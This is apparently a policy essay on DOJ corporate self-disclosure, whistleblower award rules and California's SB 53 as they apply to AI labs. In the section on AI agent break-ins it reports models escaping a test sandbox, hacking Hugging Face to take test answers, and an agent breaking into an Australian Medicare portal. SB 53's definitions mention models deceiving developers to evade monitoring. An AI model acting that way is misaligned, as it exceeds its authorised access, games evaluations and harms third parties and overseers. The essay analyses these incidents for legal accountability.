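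The discount for cooperation therefore works against the awards. Before 2023, a company that had not reported a foreign bribery case could get a discount of at most 25 per cent. That cap would lower the threshold in this example from 59 to about 49 per cent, but it would also give a company that had been caught less reason to hand over evidence and name its employees.

The model is crude. The figures of 30 and 45 per cent are invented, and a company deciding whether to report won't know its true chance of being caught. That chance can also rise during an internal investigation, because more employees learn about the misconduct and any of them could go to prosecutors.

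The result also depends on when the other costs arise. If the $20 million were a public contract that the company would lose only if prosecutors caught it, silence would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were below 40/116, or about 34 per cent. A company that gives a conviction more weight than its average cost might report even when the chance is lower. But a company that reports isn't certain to get a declination, and one that stays silent might not pay for years. Andrews and colleagues note that the deadline for bringing charges can also be a reason not to report. However, they expect future administrations to change the Department's priorities, so a company can't assume that prosecutors will keep ignoring an offence that isn't a priority now.

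Most importantly, the model treats the company as one person who cares only about its money. If the executives deciding whether to report took part in the crime, reporting could send them to prison, while shareholders would bear most of the cost if the company stayed silent and was caught. The executives might keep quiet even if the chance of being caught were 80 per cent.

### Waiting for an internal report

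Companies that take complaints seriously benefit from the window. When an employee uses the hotline, a period begins during which the company can still receive a declination despite a tip to prosecutors. The company doesn't get this protection if the employee bypasses the hotline. Andrews and colleagues advise companies to sort complaints quickly, investigate those they might need to disclose, and decide in advance what kinds of misconduct they would report.

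But the window could also encourage a company to wait. Suppose an audit in January gives the lab's executives reason to suspect that the assurance was false. If they report promptly, they give up the gain for certain. If they wait and a researcher complains through the hotline in June, they might argue that the 120 days began with that complaint. Covington thought the 120 days replaced the ordinary requirement to report reasonably promptly, and that reading would help the executives.

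Prosecutors have good grounds to reject the argument. A company must meet the policy's other requirements, and under the 2026 wording it must report as soon as reasonably practicable. An executive who had known since January would struggle to explain why the company waited until September to report. Waiting also fails if the researcher goes only to the government. The company is more likely to get away with waiting if the audit left few records, because prosecutors may believe it first learned of the problem in June.

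A company might also ask the employee to keep quiet while it investigates. Under the pilot's guidance, prosecutors can penalize a company for trying to stop someone from contacting them, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Prosecutors can also speak directly to an employee who approached them, without asking the company's lawyers for permission.

*The DOJ’s New Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, objected that the programme was "pushing whistleblowers into internal compliance programs" when they could have gone straight to prosecutors. The firm attributed this to lobbying by business groups. "Pushing" is slightly too strong, since an employee who never tells the employer can still receive an award. But reporting internally can increase the award, which encourages employees to do so, and the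 employer also benefits from an internal report.

### Reports made in a hurry

The pressure to report quickly grew in late 2026. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reported that experts worried the Justice Department's new cash rewards would push companies to rush their investigations and report before whistleblowers did, which could backfire. Because WHIP pays sooner than the awards pilot, employees may also send tips sooner.

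It is also unclear whether a tip sent only through WHIP would let a company use the 120-day exception, which is named after the awards pilot. The Department of Justice's 2025 text refers broadly to a "whistleblower submission to the Department", which could include a WHIP tip, but prosecutors wrote that text before WHIP existed.

Lawyers have worried about haste since the 120-day window was introduced. Perkins Coie called 120 days a short time to investigate serious allegations, which can require reviewing thousands of documents and interviewing dozens of witnesses. Cozen O'Connor notes that the 2026 policy expects companies to disclose facts promptly, "truthfully" and "accurately"; the 2025 version did not use the last two words in that passage. The firm warns that a company can lose credit if its account is incomplete or changes.

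By day 20, the lab's lawyers might have the salesperson's message to the customer but not yet have interviewed the researcher. If they told prosecutors that the salesperson had made up the assurance, and later learned that the manager had dictated it, they would have to correct themselves. By then, prosecutors might have questioned the salesperson as the main suspect.

But an early report doesn't have to be complete. The 2025 policy encouraged companies to come forward "at the earliest possible time" and to pass on facts as they found them, and the 2026 exception expressly covers unfinished investigations. Guidepost Solutions points out that Balt, the medical device maker, reported while it was still investigating and received a declination. Covington even saw the window as "breathing room", because without it a company could lose its chance of a declination as soon as an employee contacted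 prosecutors.

This is a good answer if the company is careful about what it claims. The lab could report that its salesperson sent a false assurance and that it doesn't yet know who approved the assurance. Cozen O'Connor's warning applies more to a company that presents a guess as a finding.

The reply is weaker when the company doesn't yet know whether there was a crime. Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the 2026 change as underscoring the Department's focus on prompt disclosure, but a company can't take back a report that proves unnecessary. The researcher wasn't sure that a second test of the model would give the same result. If repeating the tests properly took three months, the lab could use up most of its window finding out whether the assurance was false, and would still have to establish whether anyone had known it was.

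## Evidence on whether paid reporting weakens internal reporting

The 120-day window helps a company only if employees use its internal channels. Awards could give them a reason to bypass those channels, since reporting to a company hotline normally earns no money. If the researcher at the lab wrote straight to prosecutors, the lab would also lose an early chance to correct its false assurance.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether paying whistleblowers weakens internal reporting. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, built a model in which internal reports help a company prevent crime and outside reports deter it through the threat of sanctions. As the award grows, the chance of an internal report can rise or fall. One plausible reason it could rise is that managers take a complaint more seriously when they know prosecutors might pay for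 it, so employees have more to gain from complaining internally.

The best field evidence comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. It shows no sign that larger awards lead employees to bypass their employers, but it covers only employees who eventually sued.

### Employees who win awards

The SEC's rules encourage employees to report internally but discourage them from waiting long for the employer to act. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an employee who uses the employer's reporting system may receive a larger award, and one who unreasonably delays reporting may receive a smaller one. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay that year.

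The report doesn't give the share of award recipients who had first told their employer. Even a high share would be weak evidence that paid reporting doesn't weaken internal reporting, because recipients are an unusual group. In the year to September 2025 the SEC paid 48 people, turned down 275 and received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. Employees whose employer fixes the problem have little reason to contact the SEC, and those who tell nobody never appear in its records. Recipients therefore probably overrepresent people who complained internally without result, so a high share would partly reflect how often employers failed to act.

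The recent fall in the average size of awards might be a better test. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records more than $255 million paid to 47 people, or about $5.4 million each. The average was about $1.3 million in 2025 and has since reached a record low, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. If large awards had been leading employees to bypass internal reporting, more of them should now be reporting internally first. But awards usually come years after the tip, so data on recipients won't show such a shift for some time.

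The Justice Department's count of tips to its own whistleblower awards pilot also doesn't help show whether paid reporting weakens internal reporting, because it doesn't include how many tipsters had already told their employer.

### Lawsuits over fraud on the government

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied whistleblowers who brought 5,138 lawsuits under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012, whether or not they won. During those years, three federal appeals courts made suing more profitable in the regions they covered. One limited the government's power to block settlements, another let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed, and the third allowed penalties far above the damages. The researchers compared changes in those regions with changes elsewhere over the same period.

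After the decisions, the affected courts received about 6.9 per cent more lawsuits, though the estimate is imprecise. The extra suits don't look frivolous. The government spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share of suits that ended in a settlement.

The court papers covered 1,666 employee whistleblowers, of whom 897, or 54 per cent, said they had reported internally before suing. Dey and colleagues estimated that larger incentives raised this share by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.3.

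That range is narrow, but the measure has a weakness. The researchers calculated the share for each court in each year, and the average was 16 per cent, far below 54. This is probably because a court with no relevant lawsuit in a given year counted as zero. If so, extra lawsuits alone would raise the average, which could hide a small shift away from internal reporting.

A rough calculation suggests that any shift from internal reporting to the courts was modest. Suppose employees file 1,000 lawsuits, 540 after an internal report and 460 without one. If the total grows by 6.9 per cent and the proportions stay the same, about 32 more employees go straight to court. Even if all of them would otherwise have told their employer, companies lose only that many internal reports. If the proportion going straight to court also rises by 3 percentage points, they lose about 64.

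Critics of awards also argue that employees who bypass their employer are after quick money and bring weak cases. In this sample, 31 per cent of claims from employees who bypassed their employer ended in a settlement, compared with 25 per cent of claims that followed an internal report. The average settlement was between $15 million and $16 million in both groups.

The study tested larger awards in a programme that already paid. The awards pilot introduced payment for reporting some crimes that employees previously could not be paid to report, which could have a bigger effect. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a finding by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales that employees exposed 41 per cent of corporate frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act could pay them, and 14 per cent in sectors where it could not. The gap suggests that awards bring out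 more information, but it doesn't show whether the employees would otherwise have used a hotline or kept quiet.

### How employers treat internal reports

An employer's response to complaints may matter more than the award. Employees who reported internally before suing said their employers did not respond to 60 per cent of allegations, opened an investigation in only 6 per cent of cases and fired the whistleblower in 37 per cent. These figures come from people suing their employers, and such a sample will seldom include companies that handle complaints well. But in an earlier version of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, a pattern that is hard to explain by the size of the award alone.

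Few of these employees used a formal channel. They went to top management 481 times and to their direct supervisor 441 times, but used a hotline only 31 times and the legal or compliance department 124 times. Many of these internal reports might therefore have been too informal to qualify for the earlier filing date that the awards pilot offers.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a supplier of reporting systems. Internal Auditor, a trade magazine, reports that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines. Welch told the FCPA Compliance Report that companies with robust internal systems also had fewer lawsuits and fewer outside reports to regulators.

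Stubben and Welch (2018) argued in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of the research, that a high number of internal reports can mean managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that the company has more problems. If so, a company can keep employees from reporting externally by making its internal system work. But the evidence is a correlation, and well-run companies may both attract more internal reports and break fewer laws. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the government starting to pay whistleblowers.

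### Experiments with rewards and leniency

An experiment can count the people who stay silent, whom records of tips and lawsuits leave out. Butler and colleagues recruited 471 students in California and assigned them either to the public or to firms of one manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund at the public's expense, and employees decided in advance whether they would report a manager who did so.

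Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the crime cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Did the public know of the harm? | Could the public judge the whistleblower? | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
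|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by between 31 and 40 percentage points in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. The researchers could only speculate about the exception. Employees may already have felt a moral duty to people who knew they had been harmed, and the money may have weakened it. The groups were small, with 206 employees across eight conditions. The employees also had no internal channel, so the experiment shows that a reward can get people to report when they would otherwise stay silent, but not whether it diverts them from a hotline.

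Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, compared rewards with leniency. The 390 participants, in Stockholm and Rome, played in pairs as competing firms. They could discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, then undercut the agreed price and report the cartel to the authorities. An unreported cartel had a 10 per cent chance of detection in each round, and a convicted firm paid a fine of 200 points (€1).

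The treatments differed in what happened to a participant who reported alone. With fines only, the participant still paid the full fine. Under leniency, the participant paid nothing. Under the reward scheme, the participant paid nothing and received the other firm's fine. Participants reported 9 per cent of cartels with fines only, 51 per cent with leniency and 94 per cent with rewards. Average prices were 5.3 with fines only, 4.8 with leniency and 4.0 with rewards, on a scale where the competitive price was 3 and the most profitable joint price was 9.

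Rewards also led participants to try to form cartels more often than leniency did (48 per cent of the time against 38), apparently because some planned to betray their partner and collect the money. The awards pilot bars most participants in a crime from receiving awards, so the experiment is a better guide to the Justice Department's offers of leniency for companies and culpable individuals than to the pilot. It suggests that leniency alone leaves many crimes unreported.

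Payment can also discourage reporting. Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some of them money for reporting an absence. The offer could reduce reporting when employees had seen examples of the penalties their colleagues might face. Fiorin attributes this to a moral aversion to taking money for harming others.

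*Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, an experiment whose participants included auditors and accountants, also found that rewards can discourage reporting in some contexts. The researchers were interested in minimum thresholds, such as the $1 million that the SEC and the awards pilot both use, because employees who come to think of reporting as something people do for money may ignore a fraud too small to earn a reward.

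Different settings explain much of the conflict between these results. Employees in the California experiment could report a manager who earned more than they did, while the Afghan employees could report colleagues who might lose pay or worse. The studies also measured different things. The experiments recorded whether people reported at all, while the False Claims Act study recorded where people who ended up in court had first reported. A reward could therefore greatly increase reporting in an experiment but leave the share of internal reports unchanged in the False Claims Act study. Award size is a less convincing explanation, since a few dollars changed behaviour in the laboratory as much as anything did in the field.

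### What applies to AI labs

The lawsuits are the most relevant evidence here because the lab's false assurance was a fraud on a government customer. Based on that evidence, the prospect of an award probably wouldn't make the researcher bypass the lab's legal department, but having a manager who had already dismissed the test result might.

The comparison is weaker on pay. Dey and colleagues estimated the expected award at about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical whistleblower's share of 20 per cent. That was about three years' salary for an ordinary employee, and far more than the roughly $6,500 a year that whistleblowers lost in income.

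An AI researcher may have much more to lose, because labs often pay staff partly in shares. If a researcher held shares worth $3 million and news of the fraud cut their value by 5 per cent, the $150,000 loss would cancel out the expected award, even before counting any shares forfeited on dismissal. Dey and colleagues suspected that expected awards were too small to tempt senior managers, who made up only 4 per cent of the employee whistleblowers. They may also be too small to tempt well-paid researchers.

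Owning shares in the lab also gives a researcher a reason to report a problem internally rather than to prosecutors, since a problem the lab fixes quietly should do less damage to the shares' value. But it gives them a reason to stay silent too, at least while they think nobody else will report.

The other difference is that these studies concern misconduct that had already taken place or, in the experiments, that the rules defined as illegal. A researcher who finds that a model could help someone make a virus is warning about possible future harm. If there is no crime and no money to forfeit, there is no award to draw the researcher away from the lab's internal channels or to compensate them for speaking up, so much depends on whether those channels work. Stubben and Welch, quoted in Internal Auditor, found that fast-growing companies were less likely to use their internal reporting systems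 actively, and the leading AI labs have grown very fast.

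## Which discoveries inside an AI lab these rules cover

Prosecutors' offers to companies and to employees cover only crimes. The researcher's finding that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus was not evidence of a crime, so neither offer could apply until someone at the lab gave a government customer a false assurance. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

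The table shows how the rules apply to five things an employee might discover. Where it lists a declination as possible, the lab must also meet the CEP's other conditions.

| What the employee discovers | Suspected offence? | Can the lab earn a declination? | Can the employee earn an award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model is dangerous | No | No, because there is no charge to decline | No |
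| The lab hides the danger from a federal customer | Possibly fraud | Yes | Yes, if there is enough money to forfeit |
| The lab misleads investors about the danger | Possibly securities fraud | Yes | From the SEC, but probably not from the awards pilot |
| An AI agent breaks into an outside system | Unclear, because a charge needs human intent | Yes, if there was an offence | Not from the awards pilot, whose list omits computer crime |
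| The lab breaches sanctions or export rules | Yes, if the breach was wilful | Yes | Yes for sanctions, doubtful for export controls |

### A danger and no crime

If the lab reported the virus result to the Justice Department, prosecutors would have no charge to decline and no culprits to ask about. An employee who sent them the same result couldn't earn an award, even if the warning might save many lives. Releasing the model would not usually change this, because prosecutors would still need evidence of something more, such as an employee who meant to help an attacker.

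The result may still matter later, because it shows what the lab knew and when. Suppose a researcher emails the failed test result to the sales team in May, and a salesperson tells a customer in June that the model passed. The May email is then the best evidence that the statement was false and that the salesperson could have known it.

### Misleading customers and investors

Withholding a fact from a federal customer is generally fraud only if the lab has a duty to disclose it, or if the omission makes something the lab did say misleading. A contract that required the lab to report failed safety tests would clearly create that duty, while a general promise to supply reliable software would be more open to dispute.

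The rules most clearly cover a knowingly false assurance. It falls under "fraud against the United States" on the awards pilot's list. The lab could also seek a declination, though its report to prosecutors may not count as voluntary, because a contractor has a duty to tell the agency.

The list has no heading for securities fraud. The Department of Justice's original guidance did cover fraud against investors in the health care industry, which might include a company selling diagnostic software but would not ordinarily include a general-purpose AI lab. An employee reporting that a lab misled investors would do better to go to the SEC. It pays awards out of the penalties it collects in civil cases, so an award requires neither proof of a crime nor a forfeiture, and some of the rules it enforces require only negligence. The rules against securities fraud also apply to labs that raise money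 by selling shares privately.

An employee might have something to report to the SEC even if the lab has told investors the truth. Sayidali and colleagues describe an SEC rule that makes it a violation to impose an agreement forbidding people to report to the agency, whether or not the agreement silences anyone. One case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. In principle, a tip that led to a penalty of that size could earn an award.

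### When an AI agent breaks in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had not applied the filters it uses on its public models.

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers from its live database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its test with the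 breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found.

An earlier break-in took longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then on 18 June (19 June in Australia) hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

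Documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's discovery of it, and another 30 before the company told the government. A later review by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of the initial disclosure inadequate.

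Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their models, according to Tucker's (2026) Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

#### What a charge would require

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the reported conduct would probably fall within the Act if a human had done it. But prosecutors can't charge a model, and a company is guilty only through the people who act for it, so prosecutors would need a person who intended the break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended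 it.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was more open to a case, saying the Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only if the access was intentional, so careless testing alone is a poor fit.

It isn't settled who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court considered the question in a civil case about an AI agent that Perplexity offered to Amazon shoppers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. Mike Masnick of Techdirt connected the ruling with the OpenAI incident and wrote that the challenge is to work out which person did the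 accessing.

In an internal test, the lab is both the developer and the user, so the court's reasoning could point to whoever started the test. But it would not show that this person meant the agent to leave the test environment. The ruling also may not apply to internal tests, since Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes it as a decision on the facts presented.

What a lab knew beforehand could still affect its position. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. A lab that had already seen its agents escape, and then reran the same test without fixing the weakness, would find it harder to say that nobody expected a break-in, although knowing about a risk is not the same as intending the result.

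The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That description would exclude an accident during testing. Todd Blanche, by then attorney general, said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

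Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took a harder line at first. Combs (2026) reported his promise in the headline *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

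The review recommends considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model's harmful conduct. Prosecutors would then no longer have to find a person who intended a break-in. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that the US Congress may also need to act, because American hacking law assumes human intent.

#### What the lab and its employee could gain

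If American prosecutors treated a break-in as a crime, the lab could seek a declination. It would have to report the break-in to the Justice Department, since telling the victim or publishing a blog post does not count as self-disclosure. It would also have to tell prosecutors who designed the test, who approved the weaker safeguards and who saw any warnings. Blanche has told prosecutors to pursue a company only when they can identify at least one culpable individual, and after an accident there may be none.

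The CEP's deadlines are also too long for this kind of incident. A disclosure made after 30 days, the time OpenAI took to tell Australia, would probably count as prompt, because American prosecutors have accepted most disclosures made within about six months. That may be soon enough to investigate a bribe, but the owner of a computer system with an unfixed flaw needs to know within hours.

The employee would be unlikely to receive anything from the awards pilot, because the Department of Justice's current list has no heading for computer crime. The heading for financial institutions wouldn't cover the case even if the agent broke into a bank, because the original guidance limits it to violations by the institutions themselves and by their insiders or agents.

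### Sanctions and export controls

Export rules became a more immediate concern for labs in June 2026, when, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. A lab could breach these rules by letting a customer in a prohibited country use a controlled model, and could breach sanctions by selling its services to a sanctioned company. The same sale can breach both, as Extreme Networks' sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer did.

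Prosecutors must show that a breach was wilful, which roughly means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A mistake in screening customers would normally be a civil matter for the Treasury or the Commerce Department. If the breach was a crime, the CEP covers it, whether it violated sanctions or export controls.

The award list mentions sanctions offences but not export-control offences. Its heading for "trade, tariff, and customs fraud" might cover a lab that lied on the shipping documents for a server. It is harder to apply to an engineer who sends a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to a colleague abroad without any paperwork. A lab can therefore earn leniency for reporting an export crime even though an employee who reported the same crime might not be paid. If a sale broke both sets of rules, an employee's tip is more likely to qualify for an award if it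 covers the sanctions breach.

### Crimes that bring in no money

Even for a crime on the list, the employee gets an award only if the government can forfeit more than $1 million. The award depends on the money connected with the crime, not on the danger the employee exposed. If the lab hid the virus result to win a $900,000 contract, the employee would get nothing, even if someone later used the model to kill people. For a $5 million contract, the award could be at most $1.5 million.

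Some federal AI contracts are worth far less than either. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1. If a lab won such a deal through fraud, prosecutors could recover almost nothing through forfeiture, although the lab might have gained a great deal in reputation and later business. WHIP doesn't depend on a forfeiture, so it could be more useful if the fraud was on a programme it covers.

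Break-ins during testing have the same problem. The models that broke into Hugging Face took answers to a test, which brought OpenAI no income. Computer-crime law also lets prosecutors seek forfeiture of equipment used in an offence, and a lab's servers can be very expensive. But this is of little use to an employee while computer crime is missing from the list of offences eligible for awards.

### Who at a lab could collect

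The awards pilot pays individuals whether or not they work for the company they report. Its exclusions depend on a person's role and on how they learned of the crime. The Department wrote these exclusions for ordinary companies, and it isn't obvious how they apply to some jobs at an AI lab.

#### Safety evaluators

The awards pilot normally excludes compliance staff, but its guidance does not define compliance. A safety evaluator measures what a model can do, which is closer to product testing than to compliance. The neighbouring exclusions refer to "possible violations of law", and a model's capability in virology isn't one. The better reading is therefore that the researcher who tested the model is eligible.

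The argument is weaker for an evaluator whose job is to certify that each model meets the lab's contracts or legal duties. If more laws require labs to test their models for dangers, more evaluators may look like compliance staff, which could make them ineligible for awards. No known award has settled whether such evaluators are eligible.

An evaluator who is unsure whether they count as a compliance employee faces conflicting deadlines. An ordinary employee must write to prosecutors *within* 120 days for the tip to be treated as made on the date of their internal report, but a compliance employee becomes eligible only when *at least* 120 days have passed. If the rules are read literally, only a tip sent on day 120 satisfies both. The evaluator could instead write to prosecutors early and send the information again after day 120, but the guidance doesn't say whether the second submission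 would fix the problem with the first.

#### Compliance staff and executives

The exclusion clearly covers a lab's export compliance officer, who may be the first to notice a prohibited sale. The officer would have to report it internally and wait 120 days.

An executive's eligibility for an award depends partly on how they learned of the false assurance. A chief scientist who is an officer of the lab and learns of it from the researcher's complaint would also have to wait 120 days. One who learned of it first-hand, by being in the room when the manager dictated it, would not have to wait, but could still lose the award by doing nothing about it.

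#### Outside testers

Labs also hire outside organisations to test their models. These organisations can't collect an award, but their employees can, unless the lab hired the organisation for compliance, internal audit or an investigation into possible violations of law. An employee of a firm that checks what a model can do before release is in much the same position as an in-house evaluator.

Outside investigators, unlike compliance staff, don't become eligible for an award after 120 days. This matters when outsiders study an incident, because the Department could see their work as a technical study or as an investigation into possible violations of law. OpenAI, for example, said in July that it was working with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident.

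No such role excludes independent researchers who test a model without an invitation. They can qualify with their own analysis of public information if it reveals something not generally known. But they can't collect for information they obtained through a crime, such as breaking into a lab's servers, even if they did it to prove that the servers were insecure. Sayidali and colleagues add that a lab can cut off an uninvited researcher's access or sue.

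#### When the imminent-harm exception helps

Suppose the export compliance officer learns that an executive plans to send a controlled model to a sanctioned buyer next week. The sale would be a crime and could well harm national security, so the exception for imminent harm would let the officer report the plan to prosecutors to prevent it, without waiting 120 days. Under this exception, financial or physical harm to other people must be imminent, but harm to national security doesn't have to be.

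The exception wouldn't help if the sale had happened last year and the lab had no plans to repeat it, because the report could no longer prevent anything. An officer who relies on the exception can also end up without an award, because if prosecutors stop the sale in time, the lab never receives the money from which the Department would have paid it.

### Civil demands from the Federal Trade Commission

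A civil agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has put the strongest recent American pressure on labs over safety incidents. CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026) reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

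The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so it can pursue a misleading safety claim that prosecutors could not charge as fraud. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) lists the agency's rules among the possible ways to hold labs responsible for break-ins by their AI agents, but notes that existing law may offer no clear answer.

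A civil inquiry can still lead to criminal charges if someone obstructs it. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a hack of the company's systems. If someone at a lab hid an AI agent's break-in from investigators in the same way, prosecutors could prove that person's intent even if the break-in itself was an accident.

The inquiry also makes it harder to use the Justice Department's offers. Under the awards pilot, a tip isn't voluntary if a civil enforcement agency has already questioned the tipster about the same misconduct. An executive may therefore be too late to earn an award for reporting false safety claims once the FTC has asked him or her about them. The CEP also requires the lab to come forward before there is an imminent threat of a government investigation. If the lab first told prosecutors about the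 claims after receiving a subpoena on the same subject, it would struggle to show that its report was voluntary.

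## Reporting laws written for AI developers and their staff

If a test shows that a model could help an untrained person make a virus, and nobody has lied about it, the lab has no crime to report to prosecutors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is aimed at dangers of this kind. It requires developers to report certain incidents to the state and protects some of their employees from retaliation. New York and the European Union have passed comparable rules for companies, and several US senators have proposed a federal law for employees.

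### What California makes developers report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

The law is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

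- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count. The virus result otherwise fits the definition fairly well, yet the lab wouldn't have to report it as an incident. A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

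- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke the deception.

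Only the deception can qualify before anyone is harmed. Even the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 might not qualify unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in this way.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

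The virus result could become public later. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, though it can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Neither duty requires the lab to disclose the virus result outside the company before it releases the model, or at all if it never releases it.

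SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The lab's false assurance to its government customer could therefore break state law even if prosecutors couldn't prove fraud. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and only from a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

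The law lets developers decide how to assess and reduce these risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work and acting too late could leave people exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But much of the evidence arrives only after a release or an injury, which weakens the argument for this approach.

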